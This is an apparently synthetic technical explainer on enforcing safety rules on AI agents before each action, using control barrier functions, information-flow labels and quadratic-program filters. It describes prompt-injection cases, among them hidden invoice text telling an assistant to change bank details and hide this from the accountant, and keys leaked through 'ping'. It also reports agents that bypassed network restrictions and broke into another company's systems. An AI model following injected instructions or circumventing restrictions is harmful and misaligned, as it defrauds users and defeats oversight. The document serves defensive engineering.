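# Runtime Enforcement of Safety Constraints on AI Agents with Control Barrier Functions and Information-Flow Labels

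## AI agents, their actions and the check before each action

Runtime enforcement means watching a program while it runs and stopping or changing any step that would break a rule. Engineers developed it for robots, operating systems, and software too complex to verify in advance. They now also apply it to AI agents, which are language models that pay bills, send emails, edit files or steer machines on someone's behalf. Much of this enforcement relies on two older techniques. A control barrier function, which comes from control engineering, keeps a measured quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money spent today, within a safe limit. Information-flow labels, which come from computer security, record where data came from and who may see it, and are used to determine which actions that data may influence.

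### From a request to an effect

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop and take in feedback from their environment. In the loop described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of tools and the form of input each one takes. If the model needs a tool, its reply contains a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The application runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The model "never runs anything on its own", so there is always a moment between the agent's request and the action.

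An enforcement layer is a program that runs after an agent proposes an action and before the action is executed. It checks each proposed action against a rule and the facts it tracks about the environment (the state). Then it allows the action, blocks it, replaces it or holds it until a person approves. The executed action is the one that reaches the bank or the mail server, and it may differ from the proposed one.

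A small firm might use an AI assistant to pay invoices and send email. The owner has capped payments at 10,000 a day. The ledger, which lists the firm's balances and what each customer owes, is confidential, while anyone who knows the inbox's address can write to it. The assistant reads an email from the firm's paper supplier with an invoice for 1,800, looks the supplier up in the ledger, and emits a call to the "pay" tool with an account number and an amount as arguments. Before any money moves, the enforcement layer can check the payment against the cap. If the day's payments so far come to 7,000, it can calculate that this one would bring them to 8,800 and allow it.

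### Why a rule in the prompt does not bind

The owner could instead write "pay no more than 10,000 a day" and "take no orders from emails" into the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. The model will usually comply, but it receives the rules and the emails as one stream of text, and only its training gives the rules priority. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command, whatever it contains. A language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, and predicts the next token.

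Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in data that the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve it. Klerk.ru's *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ*, a post on a Russian accounting portal, gives a hypothetical example for an assistant that handles invoices. A supplier's email contains a line of white text on a white background, which states that the supplier's bank details have changed and tells the assistant to update the record, prepare the payment and not tell the accountant.

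*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose a user's data without the user clicking anything. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the AI assistant.

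How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. At least some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because contestants, unlike real attackers, saw the conversation up to the point where their text was inserted and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke.

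Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's own documentation, that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also gives a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are more mixed. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but those that came in through tools and outside content, which includes email, worked more often. Even a 2% success rate is a problem for the small firm, because a stranger can send it more than 15 emails.

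Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A spending cap therefore needs to be kept where the agent cannot change it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and places the security rules outside the model. The paper acknowledges that training a model to resist attacks helps, and that outside controls take effort and can get in the way of useful work. But it argues that whether an outside check works does not depend on why the agent proposed a forbidden action. An attacker may have planted the idea, or the model may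 have made a mistake or be pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

### Why the check comes before the effect

The firm cannot recall an email, and money sent to a thief may never come back. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards can also miss an attack, as one of the competition scenarios shows. A user asks an assistant for any urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and to leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user receives an ordinary-looking summary and has no reason to check it. A log of tool calls would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can inspect such long logs effectively. A check before execution avoids the problem by blocking the prohibited action, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count an action blocked in this way as a violation.

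Many of the rules that suit such a check are safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose violation shows at a definite moment: in the record of any run that broke it, there is a first step at which it broke. "Payments today never exceed 10,000" is a safety property. So is the rule that two robots should never collide, an example from Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. "Every supplier gets paid eventually" is not, because however late it gets, the payment might still come. Put a date on it and it becomes one. (Which rules a check before execution can enforce is a question with its own theory.)

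A violation can become unavoidable well before it is visible. Könighofer and colleagues point out that in much of the older work on enforcement, the enforcer intervenes only when the observed behaviour is about to break the rule, which may be too late for a learning system. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, allowing for a quarter-second delay, the strength of its brakes and a small margin. If something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the check must reject the command to drive on, even though the robot has touched nothing.

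The same problem can arise with spending. Suppose the firm has spent 6,500 by noon, and a debit of 3,000 that nobody can cancel is due at five o'clock. A payment of 1,000 at noon brings the total to 7,500, which is under the cap, but guarantees that the day will end over it, at 10,500. Checking only the next total would miss this. The check has to establish that some safe course of action will remain after the payment, which is the condition that barrier functions express.

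### Rules, and what they look at

The most direct way to build an enforcement layer is to write a list of rules. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing them. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. The paper's first example runs before any money transfer, tests whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or send the matter to a language model for self-examination. Self-examination returns the decision to the kind of component the check was meant to be independent of.

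In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and all the hazardous actions in a set of tasks for embodied agents, and it added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the embodied agents, they caught only about 71% of the hazards. An enforcement layer that applies its rules correctly can still miss hazards that the rules don't test for.

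The check before each action tests what state the action would lead to, such as whether it would push the day's spending over the cap or bring the robot too close to a shelf. It also tests which data shaped the action and who would receive data as a result. The invoice assistant example shows that both tests are necessary, however well either one is done.

A stranger emails the firm an invoice for 240 for a directory listing it never ordered. In hidden text, the stranger tells the assistant that the owner has approved the invoice. Paying it would raise the day's total from 1,000 to 1,240, which is an acceptable total, so a check of the total finds no problem. The payment is still wrong because the payee and the amount come from an outsider's text.

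On another day the owner tells the assistant to pay the five invoices entered in the ledger. All five are genuine, no outside text has influenced them, and the instruction comes from the most trusted person in the firm. A check on where the instruction came from therefore allows the payments, which total 12,400 and put the firm 2,400 over its cap.

The spending total also doesn't reflect breaches of confidentiality. Emailing the whole ledger to a competitor costs nothing, so the total stays the same.

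A list of permitted tools is not enough either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to "ping", a routine network command it could run without asking anyone, which sent the keys out of the machine as part of an address lookup. Running "ping" was allowed and would nearly always have been harmless, but this time the data sent with it was secret. The paper describes ordinary access control as a gate that allows or denies a request for a resource, and uses information-flow labels to govern what happens to the data after access is granted.

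### Nothing may go round the check

Neither kind of check can stop an action that never reaches it. Complete mediation means that every action passes through the enforcement layer before it reaches the environment. Tools that run outside the application can break this property. For example, some of the tools in Anthropic's guide to tool use, including web search and page fetching, run on Anthropic's servers. The application normally learns of these calls only after they have finished, so a check inside the application would come too late.

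In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had restricted the direct network connections of agents in its internal training and evaluation runs. The agents could still use a shared service that fetched software packages and could send external requests for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the agents used this service to get past the restrictions and, without any outside attacker directing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

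### Two traditions

The check on where an action leads developed from runtime verification, in which a monitor compares a running system with a formal statement of correct behaviour. Runtime enforcement added the ability to intervene. As reinforcement learning spread, researchers built "shields" to keep systems safe while they learned by trial and error. In the method Könighofer and colleagues describe, a program uses a safety rule and a model of the environment to compute in advance which actions can never lead to a violation. A pre-shield then removes unsafe actions before the system chooses, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice after the system makes it. One group wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and built shields for them. These shields suit environments with distinct states and actions. For cars and robots, which move continuously, researchers turned to other tools,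 including barrier functions.

Security labels were developed for computers that stored secret and public files together and served people with different clearances. In 1976 Dorothy Denning arranged the labels in a mathematical order and gave rules for labelling a result computed from several inputs. Later systems attached labels to program variables, running processes and whole filesystems. Database security uses a related method, marking the characters that came from a user so that they cannot be run as commands.

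Shields and label systems developed separately, with little contact beyond the theory of what a monitor can enforce. A shield needs a model of how the environment changes but doesn't record who suggested an action, while a label system keeps that record but has no model of the environment. This division is still visible in work on AI agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies on ideas from computer security, namely separating instructions from data, restricting permissions and controlling information flow. A review by Or, who comes from robotics, builds on barrier functions and stopping distances, and gives prompt injection one entry in a table of things to check. Or concludes that no line of research he reviewed supplies a complete check between a model and a physical machine. He runs a company in this field, so he has an interest in finding that gap.

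## How a control barrier function separates safe from unsafe actions

A control barrier function turns a rule about where a system may be into a limit on what it may do next. Suppose a robot is moving along a straight track towards a wall at x = 1 metre, and an agent proposes its speed u. The rule is that x must not exceed 1. When the robot is at x = 0.8, it obeys this rule at any speed, so the rule alone doesn't determine which speeds the enforcement layer should allow.

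### Measuring the margin

The first step is to choose a function h that measures how much room is left before the system reaches its limit. For the robot, h(x) = 1 − x, which is 0.2 now, zero at the wall and negative beyond it. The states where h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. For the invoice assistant, the state is the total paid today, and h is 10,000 minus that total.

The enforcement layer has to achieve forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety this way. Because the layer checks only the present action, it needs a test that keeps the system in the safe set permanently if every action passes.

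In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found such a test for systems that run without outside input. The safe set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point on its boundary. The robot may therefore drive at any speed until it touches the wall, and must then be stationary. This condition is correct, but it does not require the controller to slow the robot beforehand. Some later methods required that h never fall anywhere, so the robot could never move closer to the wall, even with 20 centimetres of free floor in front of it. The modern condition lets h fall, but more slowly as h gets smaller.

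The name comes from optimisation, where a barrier is a penalty that keeps a solution out of a forbidden region. The first functions to use the modern condition grew without limit at the edge of the safe set, as 1/h does. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, also develop the kind described here, which falls to zero at the edge. A real-time program can use this kind without handling enormous numbers, and the function is still defined if the system leaves the safe set.

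### The condition on each action

The test needs a system model, which predicts how the state changes. Control barrier functions usually assume a control-affine model:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the state x changes, f(x) is the rate of change with no action, and g(x) is how strongly the action u affects that rate. Both f and g can depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action's effect in any given state must be proportional to its size. For the robot, f = 0 because it stands still when nobody drives it, and g = 1 because u is its speed.

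By the chain rule, the margin h then changes at the rate L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u. The first term, the Lie derivative of h along f, is how fast the margin would change by itself. The factor L_g h(x) is how much one unit of action adds to that rate. The barrier condition is

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x))$$

The designer chooses a strictly increasing function α with α(0) = 0. When the current margin is h, α(h) is the fastest rate at which the system may lose margin. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region of interest, at least one available action keeps the rate of loss within this limit.

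Suppose the designer picks α(h) = 2h for the robot. L_f h is zero and L_g h is −1, since each unit of speed reduces the margin by one unit per second. The condition becomes −u ≥ −2 × 0.2, or u ≤ 0.4 metres per second. A proposed speed of 0.3 passes unchanged, but a safety filter would typically replace a proposed speed of 0.7 with 0.4, the nearest speed that passes. If the floor were a conveyor belt carrying the robot towards the wall at 0.1 metres per second, L_f h would be −0.1 and the limit would drop to 0.3.

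### Why the robot can approach the wall but not cross it

The speed limit is 1.0 at x = 0.5, 0.4 at x = 0.8, 0.02 at x = 0.99, and zero at the wall. A robot that always drives at the limit loses margin at the rate 2h, so an initial margin of 0.2 shrinks to 0.2e^(−2t) after t seconds. The margin is about 2.7 centimetres after one second and 4 millimetres after two, and it never reaches zero.

The general argument is short when α(h) = ah for some positive number a. The condition is then dh/dt + ah ≥ 0. Multiply the margin by e^(at) and differentiate:

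$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{at}h\right) = e^{at}\left(\frac{dh}{dt} + ah\right) \ge 0$$

The product e^(at)h therefore never decreases, which gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at). If the margin starts at or above zero, it never becomes negative. For other choices of α, Ames and colleagues use Nagumo's test, which requires dh/dt ≥ 0 at the boundary. The barrier condition reduces to this test there because h = 0 and so α(h) = 0.

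The proof requires that the controller's output not jump as the state changes and that the slope of h not be zero at the boundary. With h = (1 − x)³, for example, dh/dt is zero at the wall whatever the robot's speed, so a robot driving through the wall would pass Nagumo's test.

The choice of α affects how early the robot slows down. As long as the model is right, the robot stays out of the wall whichever α is used. With α(h) = 10h, the robot could move at 2 metres per second at x = 0.8, but it would then have to slow much more sharply.

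The condition also pushes the robot back toward the safe set if it has left it. If a sensor error lets the robot reach x = 1.05, the margin is −0.05 and the condition becomes u ≤ −0.1, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues call this a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors push real systems out of their safe sets.

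The condition doesn't have to rule out safe behaviour when the safe set is closed and bounded. If some control law keeps the system inside the set, then h satisfies the condition for some α, though not necessarily the one the designer picked. For an unbounded set, there may be no such α. The 2016 paper gives an example of a forward-invariant set for which no α works, because h can fall arbitrarily fast at a given margin.

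### Agents that act in steps

A payment raises the day's total in a single jump when the tool call executes, so there is no rate to limit. Most work on control barrier functions uses continuous time, according to Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025), in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, but attention has recently shifted to systems that move in steps. Even when it controls a machine, a language model usually works in steps. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe it as a slow supervisor that changes goals every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller runs beneath it at millisecond rates.

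Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended the idea to discrete time and applied it to a two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles. The usual form, as given by Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, is

$$h(\text{next}) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{now}), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

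Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. After k steps, the margin is at least (1 − γ)^k times its initial value, so it can't become negative.

The number γ plays the same role as α in continuous time, but γ must not exceed 1. If γ were 1.5, a margin of 4,000 could become −2,000 in a single step. In continuous time, α has no such limit because the condition applies at every instant. The limit returns when a computer checks the robot only at intervals. A speed of 0.4 metres per second held for half a second uses up the whole 0.2 metres, which corresponds to γ = 1, and holding it any longer drives the robot into the wall. *Zero-order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) points out that the discrete condition also gives no guarantee about what happens between two checks. That matters for a moving robot, but not for a ledger that changes only when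 the assistant pays.

Suppose the invoice assistant has spent 6,000 of its 10,000 budget. The margin h is 4,000, and a payment p would leave 4,000 − p. The condition 4,000 − p ≥ (1 − γ) × 4,000 simplifies to p ≤ 4,000γ. With γ = 0.5, the assistant may pay at most 2,000. With γ = 1, the condition only requires that the next margin not be negative, which is an ordinary spending cap. If the assistant always pays the maximum, the payments are as follows.

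| | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Second payment | 750 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Third payment | 562.50 | 500 | 0 |
| Margin left | 1,687.50 | 500 | 0 |

All three settings guarantee that the total never passes 10,000, but the lower settings also refuse payments that the firm can afford. With γ = 0.5, the paper supplier's invoice for 1,800 goes through and leaves a margin of 2,200. A genuine invoice for 1,500 then fails, because the limit is now 1,100. The assistant could still pay it in two parts, 1,100 and then 400, in which case the refusal would only have added a tool call.

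The gradual form is worth having only if something useful can happen between steps, or if larger steps bring larger errors. For example, the owner might get a message after each payment and have time to stop the next one. Or the bank might charge a 3% fee that the system model leaves out. With γ = 1, a payment of 4,000 would then cost 4,120 and break the cap, while with γ = 0.5 the largest payment would cost 2,060 and stay well under the cap. Even in this case, a plain cap of 9,700 would absorb the fee and be easier to explain to the owner. A plain limit suffices for a ledger that is exact and up to date, but usually not for a robot, because brakes and sensors are never exact and mistakes do more harm at higher speed.

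The discrete form can also require more computation. The layer has to predict the next state and evaluate h there, and the result may depend on the action in a complicated way. Agrawal and Sreenath found that choosing the action becomes a general nonlinear problem, which is harder to solve than the quadratic program used in continuous time. This difficulty doesn't arise for payments, because the next margin is calculated by subtraction.

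### A margin is not yet a barrier function

So far, the robot could change its speed instantly, which no real robot can do. In a more realistic model, the agent chooses the acceleration a, and the brakes can slow the robot by at most 0.5 metres per second each second. The state now includes the speed v as well as the position.

The old function h = 1 − x is still nonnegative exactly where the robot hasn't hit the wall, but it no longer works as a barrier. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't include the acceleration, so L_g h is zero. The condition becomes −v ≥ −α(h), which doesn't depend on the acceleration the agent chooses, so in any given state it allows either every acceleration or none.

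In control engineering, the relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate h with respect to time before the action appears. It was 1 when the agent set the speed directly, but it is 2 now that the agent sets the acceleration, which first appears in the second derivative.

What decides the robot's fate is its braking distance. At speed v it needs v²/(2 × 0.5) = v² metres to stop. At x = 0.8 and v = 0.4 it needs 0.16 metres and has 0.2, so it can stop. At v = 0.5 it needs 0.25 metres, and it will hit the wall whatever anyone does, although it is still in a state that the old h counts as safe. A better function subtracts the braking distance:

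$$h(x,v) = 1 - x - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} \qquad \text{for } v > 0$$

Here a_max is the strongest braking available. Differentiating this h once gives −v(1 + a/a_max), which contains the acceleration a, so the relative degree is back to 1. Full braking, a = −a_max, makes this derivative zero, so every state in the safe set has an action that satisfies the condition. At x = 0.8 and v = 0.4 the margin is 0.04, and with α(h) = 2h the condition becomes a ≤ −0.4, so the robot must brake with at least four-fifths of its full strength. The new safe set leaves out the states in the old one from which a crash is already certain.

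The firm's spending margin must account for money already committed, much as a vehicle's safety margin must account for its braking distance. On the day when a debit of 3,000 was due at five o'clock, the margin at noon is 3,500 if it is calculated as 10,000 minus the 6,500 already spent. Even the more gradual limit of γ = 0.5 allows the payment of 1,000, which leaves too little to cover the debit. Subtracting committed money as well reduces the margin at noon to 500 and blocks the payment. When the debit arrives, it moves 3,000 from "committed" to "spent" and leaves this margin unchanged.

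There is a more mechanical way to deal with a high relative degree. The exponential control barrier functions in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues keep the original h and put a condition on its higher derivatives. With relative degree 2, the condition is

$$\frac{d^2h}{dt^2} \;\ge\; -k_1 h - k_2\frac{dh}{dt}$$

for suitably chosen constants k₁ and k₂, and the system has to start in a state where h isn't already falling too fast. The overview uses this method to make a simulated two-legged robot place its feet on stepping stones. The method assumes, however, that the controller can produce whatever acceleration the formula requires. With h = 1 − x and k₁ = k₂ = 4, a robot at x = 0.8 and v = 0.4 meets the starting requirement, but then has to brake at 0.8, and its brakes can only manage 0.5. The robot could have stopped in time, as the braking-distance function shows, but this particular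 condition can't be met. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues offers another construction for high relative degrees, warns that it may fail when the available actions have limits, and calls the design of barriers in that case an open question.

### Where barrier functions come from

For small systems with well-understood physics, engineers derive the function by hand. The 2016 paper does this for adaptive cruise control, where a car should hold a chosen speed but keep a distance in metres of at least 1.8 times its speed in metres per second. Its first function is h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance to the car ahead and v is the speed of the following car. Because h contains the speed, its relative degree is 1. In a simulation, the car started at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second. It kept the required distance but exceeded typical comfort limits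 on acceleration and braking, because the calculation did not limit the force at the wheels. Ames and colleagues then derived two functions that take the force limits into account. One is simple and cautious, and the other gives the largest safe set that the brakes allow if rolling resistance is ignored. A function derived by hand comes with a proof, but the proof covers only the equations that model the machine, and a new machine needs a new derivation.

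If the model consists of polynomials, a computer can do some of this work by searching for a polynomial h that makes certain expressions sums of squares, which can't be negative. Finding one again proves that a set is safe for that model, though the set may be smaller than necessary.

Reachability analysis computes the set of states from which the system can still avoid failure, and this set can serve as the basis for a barrier function. The analysis can include disturbances, such as gusts of wind, by assuming the worst case within given bounds. Computation limits the method because the standard solvers divide the state space into a grid, and the number of cells multiplies with every added variable. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) puts the solvers' practical limit below five state variables. Neural networks can handle more, but someone then has to verify that the network's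 solution is accurate.

A method that needs less computation starts from a backup policy, a fixed emergency behaviour such as braking hard. For each state, the designer simulates what would happen if the system switched permanently to the backup, and defines h as the smallest margin along the way. If h is nonnegative, the backup is itself a safe action, so a safe action always exists. For the robot, using full braking as the backup gives the braking-distance formula above. For the firm, the backup is to make no more payments today. The smallest margin is then 500, after the five o'clock debit, which is the same figure as before.

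Knoedler and colleagues draw on an earlier result that any policy yields a valid barrier function in this way, though a poor policy gives a small safe set. For example, a robot whose backup is to keep rolling at its present speed would hardly be allowed to move towards the wall. The guarantee holds only if the simulation runs past the worst moment. If it ran only from noon to four o'clock, the method would miss the debit and approve the payment of 1,000. Knoedler and colleagues also built a version that allows for bounded disturbances, and it did better on a real quadcopter than the version that doesn't.

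Predictive safety filters are similar, but they search at every step for a plan that keeps the system safe after the proposed action, instead of using a fixed backup policy. The plan often ends in a set of states already known to be safe. Searching can find safe plans that a fixed backup would miss, so the filter may interfere less. But it may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem before each action, and Knoedler and colleagues note that the computation typically grows with the cube of the planning horizon.

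The remaining option is to learn h from data, which is attractive when nobody can write down the dynamics or the safe set. A neural network can represent almost any function, but training it to satisfy the barrier condition on examples doesn't guarantee that it satisfies the condition everywhere. A naive training objective can also produce a tiny or empty safe set.

In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) learn both the dynamics and the barrier, using a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. They guarantee an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, assuming that the barrier condition holds on average at each step and that the random variation in h is limited. The bound applies to the safe set that the network has learned,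 which only approximates the true one.

The bound gets weaker as the run gets longer, because it multiplies the starting margin by (1 − γ)^K, where K is the number of steps. With γ = 0.1 and 50 steps, that factor is about 0.005. The bound then guarantees very little, although the actual risk may be much lower than the bound allows. Kaypak and colleagues report better results than their baseline methods, but only in simulation.

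## How a quadratic program finds the nearest safe action

When a safety filter rejects a proposed action, it must choose a replacement. If the action is a single number, such as the robot's speed, the filter lowers it to the limit. But most actions consist of several numbers, such as two payments or the forces of a dozen motors, and many combinations of those numbers are safe. The filter usually chooses the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which it finds by solving a quadratic program.

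### The problem

Let û be the proposed action and u the action to execute. The filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ (u-\hat u)^\top W\,(u-\hat u) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad Au \le b$$

The first expression is the squared distance between the two actions. In the simplest case, W contains one positive weight for each number in the action, and the squared distance is the weighted sum of the squared changes. Each row of A and its entry in b form one linear constraint. If û satisfies every constraint, the smallest possible distance is zero and the action passes unchanged.

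Barrier conditions fit this form when the system model is control-affine. By the time the filter runs, it has measured the state x, so L_f h(x), L_g h(x) and α(h(x)) are plain numbers. Rearranging the barrier condition gives

$$-L_g h(x)\,u \ \le\ L_f h(x) + \alpha(h(x))$$

which is one row of Au ≤ b, however curved the function h may be. Further barriers add further rows, and so do limits on the action itself, such as the strength of the brakes. Engineers call the whole problem a CBF-QP.

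The constraints are linear, so every action on a straight line between two allowed actions is also allowed, which makes the set of allowed actions convex. The squared distance is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Together, these mean there is only one nearest safe action, and a solver has found it when no small step improves its answer. This makes the calculation fast. Ames and colleagues mention controllers of this type that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

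In discrete time the condition is h(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), so the action u appears inside h. Usevitch and colleagues point out that such constraints are convex only if h is concave, and the h for avoiding an obstacle usually isn't. Suppose a crane may set its next crate down anywhere except within one metre of a pillar's centre. If the agent proposes a spot 10 centimetres north of the centre, the nearest allowed spot is one metre north, but moving the proposal to 10 centimetres south moves the nearest allowed spot to one metre south. With many pillars, a solver can return a spot that is better than those around it but not the best overall. Usevitch and colleagues avoid this by separating the current position from the obstacle with a straight line and keeping the next position on the current side. This restores convexity but rules out good spots on the other side. In their simulations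 of a small two-rotor aircraft, the method was considerably faster and more reliable than solving the non-convex problem directly.

*Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Control-Affine Systems* (2023) derives a general condition under which payments and similar actions avoid this difficulty. If the limits on the state are linear and the next state depends linearly on the action, the discrete barrier condition is also linear in the action.

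### A formula for one constraint

With a single constraint aᵀu ≤ b, the filter doesn't need a solver. Suppose û breaks the constraint. The nearest allowed action must lie on the boundary, where aᵀu = b, because from any point further inside one could still move closer to û. At the nearest boundary point, sliding along the boundary can't shorten the distance either. This is true only if the slope of the distance, W(u − û), points straight against a:

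$$W(u-\hat u) = -\lambda a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \hat u - \lambda W^{-1}a$$

for some positive number λ. Putting this u into aᵀu = b gives λ = (aᵀû − b) / (aᵀW⁻¹a). If û satisfies the constraint, no correction is necessary and λ is zero. One formula covers both cases:

$$u^* = \hat u - \max(0,\ a^\top \hat u - b)\,\frac{W^{-1}a}{a^\top W^{-1}a}$$

In the earlier example, the firm has spent 6,000 that day and, with γ = 0.5, the next step may use at most 2,000. The assistant proposes two payments, 2,000 to the paper supplier and 1,000 to a courier. The constraint is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2,000, so a = (1, 1), and the proposal exceeds the limit by 1,000. With equal weights, aᵀW⁻¹a = 2, so λ = 1,000/2 = 500. The filter cuts each payment by 500 and executes payments of 1,500 to the supplier and 500 to the courier.

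Now suppose the owner cares more about keeping the supplier's payment unchanged and sets the weights to (3, 1). Then W⁻¹a is (1/3, 1), aᵀW⁻¹a is 4/3, and λ is 750. The supplier's payment falls by 250 and the courier's by 750, which gives (1,750, 250). The total is still 2,000, but the reductions are now in inverse proportion to the weights.

### Several constraints at once

The formula can go wrong when there is more than one constraint. Suppose the assistant proposes payments of 2,800 and 200. The excess is again 1,000, and with equal weights the formula gives (2,300, −300). The total is right, but the filter can't take 300 back from the courier. Raising the negative payment to zero gives (2,300, 0), which is over the limit again. The correct answer when both payments must be nonnegative is (2,000, 0).

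To verify this, one can use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. Every constraint gets a multiplier like λ, which measures how strongly that constraint pushes the answer away from û. An action is the nearest allowed one exactly when it satisfies all the constraints, no multiplier is negative, only constraints that hold with equality have a multiplier above zero, and the pushes add up to the whole correction. At (2,000, 0) the correction is (−800, −200). The spending limit pushes both payments down by its multiplier λ, and the rule against negative payments pushes the second one up by its multiplier μ:

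$$-800 = -\lambda, \qquad -200 = -\lambda + \mu$$

So λ = 800 and μ = 600. These values pass the test because neither is negative, both constraints hold with equality, and the lower bound on the first payment has a multiplier of zero, since that payment is positive.

The condition on the multipliers rules out allowed actions that are not the nearest. Paying nothing, (0, 0), satisfies every constraint, but the equations would then require a multiplier of −2,800 for the lower bound on the first payment. The negative sign means that raising the first payment above that bound would give an allowed action closer to the proposed one.

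*Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) turns this test into a procedure. The filter first corrects û with a formula that uses only the constraints û breaks, and accepts the result if it passes the test. Otherwise it tries each combination of constraints that might hold with equality until one passes. A combination can have at most as many constraints as the action has numbers, so two payments and three constraints give seven combinations, including the empty one. When û breaks a single constraint, the formula is certain to work if the correction doesn't move the action towards any other boundary. That condition is stricter than necessary, since in the first example the correction moved both payments towards zero, but they had enough room.

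The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the states divide into regions, and that in each region the same constraints bind and one formula gives the answer. Its filter avoids searching every combination by using the current formula until a quick test shows that the system has left the region, and only then calling a solver.

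### When no action passes

Sometimes the quadratic program is infeasible, which means that no u satisfies every row. This happens with the robot in the exponential example, which has to brake at 0.8 but can brake at no more than 0.5. Rules that are reasonable individually can also conflict. For example, if the owner adds a rule that a tax instalment of at least 2,500 must go out in the next step, that rule conflicts with the limit of 2,000.

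Mestres and colleagues note that combining several barriers into one function may shrink the safe set and still not guarantee a solution. It is better to find conflicts between barriers before the system runs. For linear systems with linear safety limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that certify a whole region of states as free of such conflicts. It also identifies conflicts that no tuning of the barrier conditions can remove.

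If a conflict does arise at runtime, many filters fall back on a slack variable δ, which lets the program break a constraint at a price:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \|u-\hat u\|^2 + \rho\,\delta^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ \ge\ -\delta$$

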